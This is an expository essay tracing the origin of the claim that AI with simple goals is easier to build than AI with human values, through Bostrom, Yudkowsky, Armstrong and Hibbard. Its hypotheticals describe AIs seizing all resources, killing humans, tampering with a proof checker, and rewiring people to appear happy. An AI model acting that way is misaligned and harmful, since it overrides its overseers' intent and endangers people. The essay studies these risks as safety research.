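# Origins of the claim that AI with simple goals is easier to build than AI with human values

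## What the claim says and the picture of AI behind it

The claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build than an AI with human values, here called the ease claim, is one step in a longer philosophical argument about the dangers of very capable machines. Its best-known statement is in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how intelligence and motivation relate in artificial agents. Bostrom asked readers to imagine an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He also described an AI that calculates decimal places of pi forever and one that tries to bring about as many paperclips as possible. He then remarked that "it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with human-like values and dispositions.

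The paper states the claim in one sentence, and Bostrom returns to it in the conclusion with a hedge. He writes that with deliberate effort, people might manage to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that values human welfare or moral goodness. But he says that building one that values only the decimals of pi is no less possible and "probably technically easier".

The remark about effort shows why the ease claim mattered. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom argued that agents with almost any goal would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to themselves, and that humans are certainly a resource and possibly a threat. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would therefore be dangerous without any malice. That argument alone shows that somebody could build a dangerous machine, and the ease claim adds that careless people probably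 would. A team that wants above all to get a working AI, and gives little thought to its goals, will choose whichever goal is easiest to give it. If the easiest goals are simple ones, and simple goals are dangerous, such a team will build a dangerous machine by default.

An AI project can also go wrong without having a simple goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper written at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that builders may install exactly the goal they chose and later realise they wanted something else. So there could still be reason to worry about powerful AI even if simple goals were not easier to build. But the reason for expecting a pi calculator or a paperclip maker in particular would no longer hold.

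### Agents, goals and utility functions

In this literature, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) required an AI to pursue goals by acting in the world, to foresee to some degree what its actions will lead to, and to choose the actions it believes will best serve its goals. He meant his arguments to cover every kind of architecture, from theorem provers to neural networks. Armstrong used a rougher, informal definition based only on behaviour, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this definition, a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. Neither definition requires the goal to be a separate component of the machine.

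A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it pursues as a means. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips but does scientific research, or pretends to be nice, because doing so will lead to more paperclips later. The research is a subgoal, and the AI would drop it if it stopped helping. According to the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), Bostrom's later book never defines "final goal", though the idea is fairly straightforward. The post also says that Bostrom, when he answers critics, relies on the assumption that programmers could give an AI final goals that stay fixed and override everything else.

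A utility function puts such wants into numbers. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a higher number means that the agent wants that outcome more. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what will follow from an action, it weights each number by a probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) × U(o)

where P(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes that could follow. An agent that maximizes expected utility works out this figure for every action open to it and takes the action with the highest.

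Suppose an agent's utility function counts paperclips, and the agent has money for one machine. The old model makes 100 clips with probability 0.9 and breaks down, making none, with probability 0.1. The experimental model makes 300 clips with probability 0.5 and otherwise none. The old model's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and the experimental model's is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150. The agent buys the experimental model, even though that model is more likely to make no clips.

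### The classical design

The formula suggests a way to build a machine, and much of the early writing on AI risk assumes a machine of this kind. It has three parts. The world model takes a candidate action and returns the probability of each outcome, which is P(o|a) in the formula. The utility function takes an outcome and returns its score. The planner proposes candidate actions, uses the other two parts to add up the probability-weighted scores for each one, and picks the action with the highest total. The agent then takes that action, observes what happens, updates its world model and repeats the process.

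In the paperclip example, the world model supplied the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the utility function supplied the values 100 and 300, and the planner did the arithmetic. If we put a minus sign in front of the utility function, every extra clip counts against an outcome. The old machine then scores −90 and the experimental one −150, so an agent that must buy one of them buys the old one. The agent now avoids paperclips instead of making them, but its probabilities and planner are unchanged, so it is just as good at predicting how many clips a machine will make. The design therefore suggests that any goal will fit, because only the utility function specifies the goal and the other parts work the same way whatever the goal is.

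Yudkowsky illustrates the separation with a hypothetical bribe. If rich aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how many clips a given plan would yield, or searching for a plan that yields many. An agent that wants clips for their own sake needs to answer only the same two questions. Armstrong reached a similar result by combining two AIs. One is an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the consequences of actions. The other has ordinary human ability and some goal G. It asks the oracle what each option would lead to and picks the option that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G, whatever G may be. Someone who denies this has to explain why a general skill at prediction would work for some goals and fail for others.

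According to the notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Bostrom's book also describes an idealized version of this picture, a Bayesian agent that combines a rule for learning from evidence with a rule for making decisions. Nobody could build this agent, but it serves as a standard for judging imperfect ones.

Armstrong recognized that this picture does not fit every agent. He wrote that substituting one goal for another is trivial if the utility function is prescriptive, meaning that programmers write it into the AI's program. But a utility function can also be descriptive, an outside summary of preferences that the agent has in some other form, and then there may be no line of code to replace. He listed neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings among the agents that lack a clear and separate utility function, and he spent most of his paper looking for other routes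 to the same conclusion. Yudkowsky adds that even a cleanly specified design may accept only some goals. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Its architecture would not easily take a goal about objects in the world, such as creating large diamonds.

Within the classical design, the claim that simple goals are easier to build follows almost directly. Every AI of a given ability needs the same world model and the same planner, whatever its goal. The work of building an AI with goal G is therefore the work of building those shared parts plus the work of writing a utility function for G, and the easiest AI to build is the one whose utility function is easiest to write. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, assumed this design when he imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and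 must express that goal in computer code as a function over possible worlds. The argument depends on this design, and how well the design fits systems that get their behaviour from training is a separate question.

### The orthogonality thesis

The central theoretical claim of Bostrom's paper is a different and more modest one, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle and with a few exceptions, an agent of any level of intelligence could have any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom or good judgement about the ends themselves. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is plotted on one axis and goals on the other, almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

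The exceptions are minor. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold very complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for an agent to function with, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one where checking what the goal is takes twenty years. Human values presumably fall well within the limit, since humans already have them.

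The orthogonality thesis does not include the ease claim. The thesis is about which agents are possible, while the ease claim compares how hard two possible agents would be to build. Bostrom noted in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent either an arbitrary final goal or one that respects human beings, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligent part. He treats the two kinds of goal alike here. The ease claim could still be true if a goal such as counting grains of sand were also hard to install, because the claim is only that human values are harder.

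Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or otherwise defective, and that pursuing the goal takes no more thought than the goal itself demands. This concerns how hard it is for the agent to work out how to get what it wants, and leaves open how hard it is for a builder to make the agent want it. Yudkowsky also reports an objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, though he is unsure he has it exactly right. Christiano gave significant probability, though not his highest, to the idea that only some goals would stay stable in a powerful real-world AI, perhaps only goals about its own sense data, because people cannot adequately supervise the others during retraining. If so, human-friendly goals could be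 among the unstable ones, and some goals would be much harder to build into an AI than others.

People who cite the orthogonality thesis have sometimes confused possibility with likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to the name. The most popular comments on two discussion threads about statistics took "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated". On that reading, the thesis would imply that an AI is extremely unlikely to end up with goals that suit humans, but Bostrom's thesis does not imply this. To show that AIs with unsuitable goals are likely as well as possible, an argument needs a premise about how AIs come to have their goals, and the ease claim is one candidate.

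### Writing down, measuring and installing

"Easier" can refer to three separate tasks: writing a goal down exactly, measuring by program how far the world meets it, and installing it in a system so that the system pursues it. A goal can be easy in one respect and hard in another. "As many blue whales as possible" is close to exact, but a program running in a server room cannot count the whales. A restaurant can find out whether customers like the soup by asking them, as long as they answer honestly, without stating exactly what makes soup good. A teacher can say precisely that a pupil should read for pleasure every evening, and can count the pages, but still fail to make the pupil want to read.

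Description length offers a mathematical measure for the first task. Also called Kolmogorov complexity, it is the length of the shortest program that states something exactly. The one-line program `print("01" * 500000)` states a string of a million characters, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no exact description much shorter than the full list. Description length depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program can always include a translator from one language to another, and the translator has the same length whatever it translates. The ease claim is most precise when stated in terms of description length. A simple goal has a short description, whereas human values, according to Yudkowsky's thesis of the complexity of value, do not.

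A goal's description length measures only how hard the goal is to specify. Yudkowsky gives the example of making the SHA512 hash of a digitized record of the whole universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that scrambles any file into a string of 512 bits. This goal fits into a sentence but is hopeless in every other way. Nobody could measure the hash, and nobody could work out how to influence it, even for a colossal reward.

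If a goal can be measured, it may be possible to give that goal to an AI. Armstrong observed that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards the agent for reaching the states the goal calls for. He set aside the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a machine come to stand for things outside it, which is a major omission for goals about the outside world. He also described a design that doesn't need a planner connected to a utility function. One part of the AI measures progress toward the goal and punishes or erases the rest if progress falls short. The rest is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything, so it works toward the goal in order to survive. The measuring part need not be very intelligent. Armstrong concluded that such combinations could produce a human-level AI with any easily measurable goal, which favours simple goals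 if those are the easy ones to measure. The design presupposes an AI that already values its survival, so someone must have given it that goal by other means.

Installing goals in an AI is a research problem called value loading. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, describes it as the problem of how to cause an AI to pursue one's goals. It lists several methods, including coding the values by hand and artificial selection modeled on human evolution. In the classical design, installing hand-coded values takes almost no work once the utility function is finished, because the design already has a place for it. Other methods have no such place, and some need no written goal at all.

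Armstrong drew a conclusion from this that runs against the claim that simple goals are easier to build. He judged human goals the easiest to try to implement, because human minds are the only real model of general intelligence people have and human goals are the ones they understand best. The clearest case is a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind, which would already have that person's motivations without anyone having to state or measure them. Bostrom allowed for this kind of inheritance but warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt the goals. Builders who started from an emulation would need to do extra, difficult work to give it a passion for paperclips. Armstrong suggested starting with a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and directly editing the goal to replace lives with paperclips, and he called the editing the more speculative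 step.

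## Yudkowsky's 2001 example of an AI asked to prove a theorem

Proving a theorem looks like an ideal simple goal, because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly and a program can check the proof. Eleven years before Bostrom's paper, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how an AI with this goal could kill everyone. In the example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky called this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe.

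Yudkowsky wrote in his glossary that, as he recalled, he first heard this version, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, the co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He gave no date or publication. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a community wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, says the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. An earlier wording of the entry nearly matches Yudkowsky's glossary, so it is probably a copy and not separate evidence. A 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* states without qualification that Minsky suggested an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers, but it paraphrases him and does not quote him. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lists a 1984 work by Minsky beside Yudkowsky's, but only as further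 reading on machines whose rules have unintended results. Yudkowsky's memory of the remark is the only first-hand account among these sources. It is reasonable evidence that Minsky told some version of the story, but it doesn't show what Minsky meant the story to prove.

### Supergoals, subgoals and affirmations

*Creating Friendly AI* is a book-length design study published by the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean behaviour that people would generally recognize as benevolent. His working definition was that an AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. Most of the study is about how to build an AI that has these goals and keeps them as it grows more capable.

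Yudkowsky called a final goal a "supergoal". A subgoal's value comes entirely from whatever it is likely to bring about. In one of his examples, doing A is worth 14.81 points more than not doing it. If some event E has an 83 percent chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29 points. If the AI later learns that A's advantage is only 10.06 points, the value of E falls to 8.35.

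Yudkowsky called a system "cleanly causal" if one can view it as containing only decisions, final goals and beliefs. In such a system, a subgoal is a belief that one event leads to another, and an event is desirable only so far as the AI expects it to lead to a final goal. Yudkowsky called this property "leads-to-supergoal-ness". With enough computing power, the AI could do without subgoals and work out how far each possible action would fulfil the final goal. Such an AI would be very close to the classical expected-utility agent. Subgoals are shortcuts that save the agent from redoing the whole calculation for every decision.

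In a Friendly AI of this kind, Friendliness is the only final goal. Curiosity and self-improvement are valuable because a more knowledgeable and capable Friendly AI could do more good. A young AI may not see these connections, so the programmers tell it about them in what Yudkowsky called "programmer affirmations", which the AI treats as evidence. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to affirm this 90 percent of the time if it is true, and 0.01 percent of the time if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the idea is true and affirmed in 9,000, and false but affirmed in 9. Once the AI reads the affirmation, its probability rises to 9,000/9,009, or about 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky admitted that he made up the numbers, but the proportions show how a single sentence from a trusted programmer can make the AI nearly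 certain.

An affirmation therefore changes what the AI believes but not its final goal. Yudkowsky held that programmers never have a valid reason to make something a final goal for the AI if they want it only as a means. If they want the AI to improve itself because a better AI would help people, they should give it that reason too.

### Two routes to the catastrophe

Yudkowsky presented the theorem prover as a case of "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the final goal it was meant to serve. A Friendly AI would work on the Riemann Hypothesis because someone asked it to and fulfilling requests is part of Friendliness, but destroying the solar system to do so would kill the person who asked. He compared the mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks, and elsewhere to finishing a tower of blocks by pulling out the bottom block to use as the capstone.

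In a cleanly causal system, the AI should not destroy the solar system to get computing power for the proof. More computing power usually helps to produce a proof, and a proof usually pleases the person who wanted it. But getting the computing power this way never pleases that person, so the plan inherits no value from the request. An AI that carried it out anyway would have made an error by its own standards.

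Yudkowsky thought one way the error could still occur was through shortsightedness, where the AI does not look far enough ahead, or does not know enough, to see what its plan will do to people. He proposed simple warning signs, such as the mass in grams that an action would affect, to prompt the AI to think harder about consequences. He also argued that an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice that doing so isn't Friendly, and that if such mistakes were a serious problem, harmless versions would turn up in the laboratory first. This argument works only for an AI that already has Friendliness as its final goal. Intelligence helps such an AI avoid mistakes, but it does not protect people from an AI that sees exactly what will happen to them and has no goal that conflicts with it.

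In the other route, the programmers make solving the Riemann Hypothesis a final goal, perhaps the only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The resulting AI is much like Bostrom's later examples, which have one simple final goal and no interest in people. But Yudkowsky's diagnosis was about how the AI got this goal. The programmers wanted a proof as a means to other things, and they gave the AI the goal of finding a proof without those other things. The AI was never told that somebody has to be alive to read the proof, or that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. So even here he described a fault in the structure of the goals, although the result is also a badly chosen final goal.

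Yudkowsky expected people to make a milder version of this mistake because an unconditional command feels stronger and seems to leave no loopholes, not because simple goals are easier to program. He thought this would tempt people who worry about controlling AIs to turn some rule or task into a final goal. In his view, doing so makes matters worse, since the AI loses the context that would help it understand what the command was for.

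### The exchange with John Marlow

Yudkowsky was using the example in arguments before he launched version 1.0 of the study in June 2001. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology, John Marlow posted a joke in which HAL, the computer from the film *2001*, calls a press conference to announce a solution to AIDS in Africa, the troubles of the Middle East and disease in general. The solution shown on the screen is "ELIMINATE CARBON-BASED BIPEDS." On 30 April, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Singurapture*, replied, "Why, look, it's a subgoal stomping on a supergoal", and linked to his discussion of the error and to the glossary entry on the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. Marlow (2001), under the same title, answered that he had been making a point humorously, and that some problems will go away only if people do, because "We're buggy."

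In a message of 1 May, which Marlow quoted in his next reply, Yudkowsky asked Marlow to actually follow the links. He wrote that Marlow had just reinvented the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, which was "not a plausible failure of Friendliness" for the kind of architecture he had described. Marlow replied that he had followed the links.

Yudkowsky used the example here to say that a sound design prevents a familiar disaster. He also treated HAL's plan and the theorem prover's as the same error, although ending disease and war is a humane aim and proving a theorem is not. In both cases, the AI pursues only part of what people want. But his answer depends on how HAL is built. If HAL's final goal is human welfare, then killing everyone is a mistake, and a cleanly causal system should catch it. If its final goal is only that there be no disease and no war, killing everyone achieves the goal completely,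 and no subgoal has overridden anything. Marlow's joke fits both readings, but the second is more worrying.

### How hard Yudkowsky thought benevolence would be

In his discussion of the theorem prover, and in the study's policy chapter and list of frequently asked questions, Yudkowsky did not say that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than a benevolent one. He did compare an AI project that works on Friendliness with one that doesn't, and he expected the difference to be small.

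Yudkowsky thought Friendliness might require deep understanding, even compared with what is needed to create AI at all. But he expected even a project racing to build a powerful AI to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on everything else. If the rest of the AI took a million hours, Friendliness would take at most 100,000, so a project that left it out would save no more than about 9 percent of the total. He expected differences in funding and researchers' ability to matter more.

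His estimate was low because he did not plan to write human values down. He divided the work into getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, to be able to learn what is Friendly, and to want to learn it. He thought the ability to learn was probably harder to build than the wish to learn, but any AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness would already have a general ability to learn, so only the wish was a problem specific to Friendly AI. With a good enough architecture, programmers might in theory need only to answer the AI's questions about real and imaginary decisions and let it generalize from the answers.

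In the classical design, by contrast, programmers would have to write human values into the utility function. Yudkowsky's plan moves much of that work into the parts that every AI needs, so a theorem prover's builders would have to do it too. The theorem prover would still be easier to build, because nobody has to make it want to learn about human values. How much easier depends on how hard it is to make an AI want that, and his estimate of the hours was a prediction from his own theory, not a measurement. In later work, he put much more weight on the complexity of human values.

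He also described conditions under which careless projects would have an advantage. As computing power grows, he argued, building an AI takes less skill, while inventing a workable theory of Friendliness takes as much as before. In 2001 he believed that AI was still the harder problem, but he expected this to reverse eventually. With enormous computing power, a project could breed an AI by trial and selection instead of designing it. Friendliness would then be harder, though "not too much harder", and teaching it could become the largest part of the programmers' work. A project that skipped this step would finish first. He thought humanity might survive if ten leading projects were competing under these conditions, but not if there were a hundred. This argument is the closest to Bostrom's worry about teams that just want a working AI, but Yudkowsky did not predict here that the careless project's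 AI would have a simple goal.

### Stating, checking and installing the goal

A theorem is an easy goal to write down. The Riemann Hypothesis, for example, is equivalent to a statement that fits in a few lines of code and needs little beyond school arithmetic and logarithms. For a whole number n, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n, the divisors of n add up to no more than H + e^H × ln(H). For n = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the formula gives about 12.83.

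Success is also easy to measure. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps. It needs no insight into prime numbers, and it returns yes or no.

But "prove the Riemann Hypothesis" is not yet a goal an agent can act on. Whether a valid proof exists is a mathematical fact that no action can change. The goal has to be about something physical, such as a certain file containing a proof the checker accepts. The programmers also have to specify which checker they mean, since an AI whose only goal is a "yes" could get it by tampering with the program.

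The proof checker also ignores how the AI got the proof. Suppose the utility is 1 if the file comes to contain a valid proof and 0 if it doesn't, and that the AI has a 0.90 chance of success with the computers it has and a 0.91 chance if it converts the solar system. It will convert the solar system, because 0.91 is more than 0.90. Yudkowsky argued, without numbers, that the gain from total conversion might be extremely minor, but the AI would still prefer it if its goals gave no weight to how the matter is arranged now. He also observed that an AI with a one-time goal like this has no further reason to exist once it succeeds, but that does not restrain it beforehand.

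The programmers could subtract 0.05 for using hardware outside the laboratory. Conversion would then score 0.86, and the AI would keep using the computers it has. But this limit isn't part of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the proof checker can't enforce it. Somebody has to define it, decide whether it covers rented servers or mathematicians whom the AI persuades to help, and find a way to detect violations. Yudkowsky's measure of grams of matter would not be enough by itself, because he meant it to prompt the AI to think harder, not to forbid anything.

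Installing the goal takes little extra work. Like the classical design, Yudkowsky's architecture has a place for a final goal, where programmers could put the theorem instead of Friendliness. He called that stupid, but he did not say it would be technically difficult. The difficult addition is the limit on resources. A careless team can leave it out, and in his example the AI without that limit destroys the solar system. The claim that AI with simple goals is easier to build therefore holds up well for a theorem prover without a resource limit.

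## The AI trained on smiles and the complexity of human values

Programmers could write a theorem prover's goal in a few lines of code. In the same year that Yudkowsky described the theorem prover, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a goal for AI that nobody would have to write down. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted machines whose main innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans, and he thought they could learn from examples what makes humans happy.

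### Learning to recognize happiness

Hibbard started from the weakness of rules such as the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. He thought such laws would always be ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes in them. He preferred to build on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and repeats whatever earns a reward. He argued that animals learn this way, and that their basic values, such as eating and avoiding pain, determine what counts as a reward. He thought a machine could learn good behaviour for itself if people chose its values well.

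People would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. People would then "hard-wire" what these machines learned into more complex machines, as fixed values that reward a machine when people are happy and punish it when they are unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

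The simple machines would learn by what Hibbard later called supervised learning. A program receives examples with the right answers and adjusts itself until its own answers match. After training on enough recordings labelled "happy" or "unhappy", it should be able to label new ones. In the classical design, this trained recognizer would replace the hand-written utility function. Nobody has to define happiness, because the labels record the judgments of the people who attached them.

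Hibbard saw some dangers in his plan. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 8, 6 and 1, which average 5. If the unhappiest person dies, the average rises to 7, so a machine that maximizes the average has a reason to let that person die. Hibbard wanted machines to act like a mother who values each of her children and gives most of her energy to the child who needs it. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give machines any values that serve their own interests.

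### Tiny smiling faces and camouflaged tanks

Yudkowsky thought the problem was the recognizer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In June 2006, he circulated a draft of a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which applied this example to Hibbard's proposal. He asked whether a trained network would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence with that network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces, because they would need far less material than people do and the AI could make far more of them.

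Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army to show how a recognizer could go wrong like this. In the version in his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks, and trained the network on half of each set. The network classified all 100 remaining photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon ran its own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

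Yudkowsky warned in a note to the chapter that the story might be apocryphal, because he could not find a first-hand report. The story as people usually tell it is an urban legend, and people who later searched for its source found mostly accounts that cited one another. It therefore illustrates Yudkowsky's point but is not evidence for it. He maintained that such failures are a serious concern for people who build and test neural networks.

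The mathematical version of the point does not depend on the story. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures with four pixels, each black or white. A rule that sorts them into smiles and non-smiles gives each picture a yes or a no, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If someone labels ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit every label but disagree about the other six pictures. Yudkowsky used a black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side. There are 2^65,536 such pictures, and the number of rules is 2 raised to that number. No realistic set of labels could narrow the rules down to one.

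Yudkowsky imagined an AI trained on three smiles labelled as positive, and on frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled as negative. After it becomes superintelligent, it encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. One rule that fits the training data counts only human smiles, and another also counts the molecular smiley faces. The training data don't determine which rule the AI learns, because both rules give the same answer for every labelled example. A learning program therefore needs some built-in preference for certain rules over others, which researchers call its inductive bias.

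### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard replied to the draft on 5 June 2006. He wrote that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, and that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures of smiley faces. In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

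Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Any superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human face, because the images differ. Whether it counts the smiley face as an instance of its goal depends on the rule inside it. People likewise know that an artificial sweetener contains almost no energy, but they still like the taste. In his message of 6 June, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody hands the AI its code to check for mistakes, because "The AI *is* the code." He admitted that he had spent some years judging how stupid a system was by how far it strayed from what he wanted.

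He was right about the 2001 design. Hibbard planned for relatively simple machines to learn the recognizer and for people to then lock it in place, so the later machine's intelligence would not improve it. A more accurate recognizer would make fewer mistakes, but people would still have trained and tested it on the kinds of things that existed at the time, and it would later have to classify things that only a superintelligence could make.

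Hibbard had already changed this part of his plan in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), which proposed a machine made of several interacting learning processes. One set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by agreement from the humans it currently recognizes. Another set learns how to act in the world, and is rewarded for human happiness as the first set currently defines it. Hibbard made the change because he expected the world to keep changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines, which would make a fixed recognizer less safe. He also proposed counting people who have died at the lowest possible level of happiness. In the example of three people with scores of 8, 6 and 1, the death of the person scoring 1 would then lower the average from 5 to about 4.7, if the lowest score is 0.

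During the exchange, Hibbard disavowed hard-wiring, although he was not sure it would always fail. On 15 June he argued that humans largely agree on how to classify things, and that they understand one another through this agreement. He said a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as humans do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". He thought Yudkowsky needed to show that reinforcement learning in general must fail at being either intelligent or friendly, not just that one poor algorithm does.

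Hibbard's argument depends on his "if". An AI rewarded for agreeing with humans has a strong reason to learn what they mean by happiness. But "agreement from humans" is another category that the AI has to recognize, and there may be easy ways to produce what the AI counts as agreement. Yudkowsky suggested that the revised AI would make vast numbers of things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. Hibbard's design could lead to this, but Yudkowsky didn't show that it was likely. That would depend on which rule the AI learned, and neither man had specified an algorithm.

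Yudkowsky also argued that the AI could fail even if its idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would appear to work well. Once it was powerful enough, it could take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and copy them.

Hibbard eventually reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. An AI could have this fault even if it recognized satisfaction perfectly. Hibbard called the fault the true error in his idea, and maintained that the claim about smiley faces was wrong but now moot.

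In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard still held that AI should learn human values statistically, because humans cannot adequately describe them with rules. To deal with the error, he proposed a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the point of view of humans at another time. If present-day people do the judging, the AI gains nothing by making future people easier to please. The title page of the 2015 edition lists his affiliations as the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

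### Why human values might have no short description

Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could write human values down as a few rules. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, with an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is inside a burning building, so the owner specifies that she should end up far from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner also specified that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

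*Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained AI alignment, sets out the case for Yudkowsky's thesis that human values have no short description. The thesis concerns an AI that must do the right things without learning anything more from humans after its programmers finish it. The entry notes that a nice AI might not be especially hard to build if AIs with human values were barely more complex than AIs that maximize diamonds. The argument that AIs with human values are much more complex has three premises.

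Human values are intrinsically complex, meaning that they consist of many separate facts that no single simple rule generates. Arbital supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, justice, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these might seem to be only means to others. Freedom often makes people happier, so an AI that cares only about happiness might give people a little more freedom. But if the AI were powerful enough, it could get more happiness by making many brains and setting each one to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Someone who thinks this outcome is bad therefore doesn't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

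Even one item on the list may need a long description. Arbital gives the example of someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The person explains that relationships should be real, not hallucinated, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each explanation adds a fact that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

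**Incompressibility.** A long list can still have a short description if some principle generates it. The incompressibility premise is that no such principle exists for human values. Arbital cites failed attempts to find one, including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's effort to reduce all value to pleasure. It also points out that most long strings have no short description. There are at most 256⁹⁹⁰ programs of 990 bytes, but 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes, so programs of 990 bytes or fewer can produce fewer than one in a trillion trillion of those strings. Arbital gives a weaker bound of 1 in 1,024.

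This calculation is correct for strings chosen at random, but human values are not random, because evolution and culture shaped them. The laws of physics also show that a short description can cover a great deal. The failed attempts are therefore better evidence than the calculation, though they do not rule out that another attempt could succeed. Arbital's claim that one page of Python code could not hold Frankena's list is also an informed guess. The entry concedes that nobody can establish it definitely without first settling what makes something valuable.

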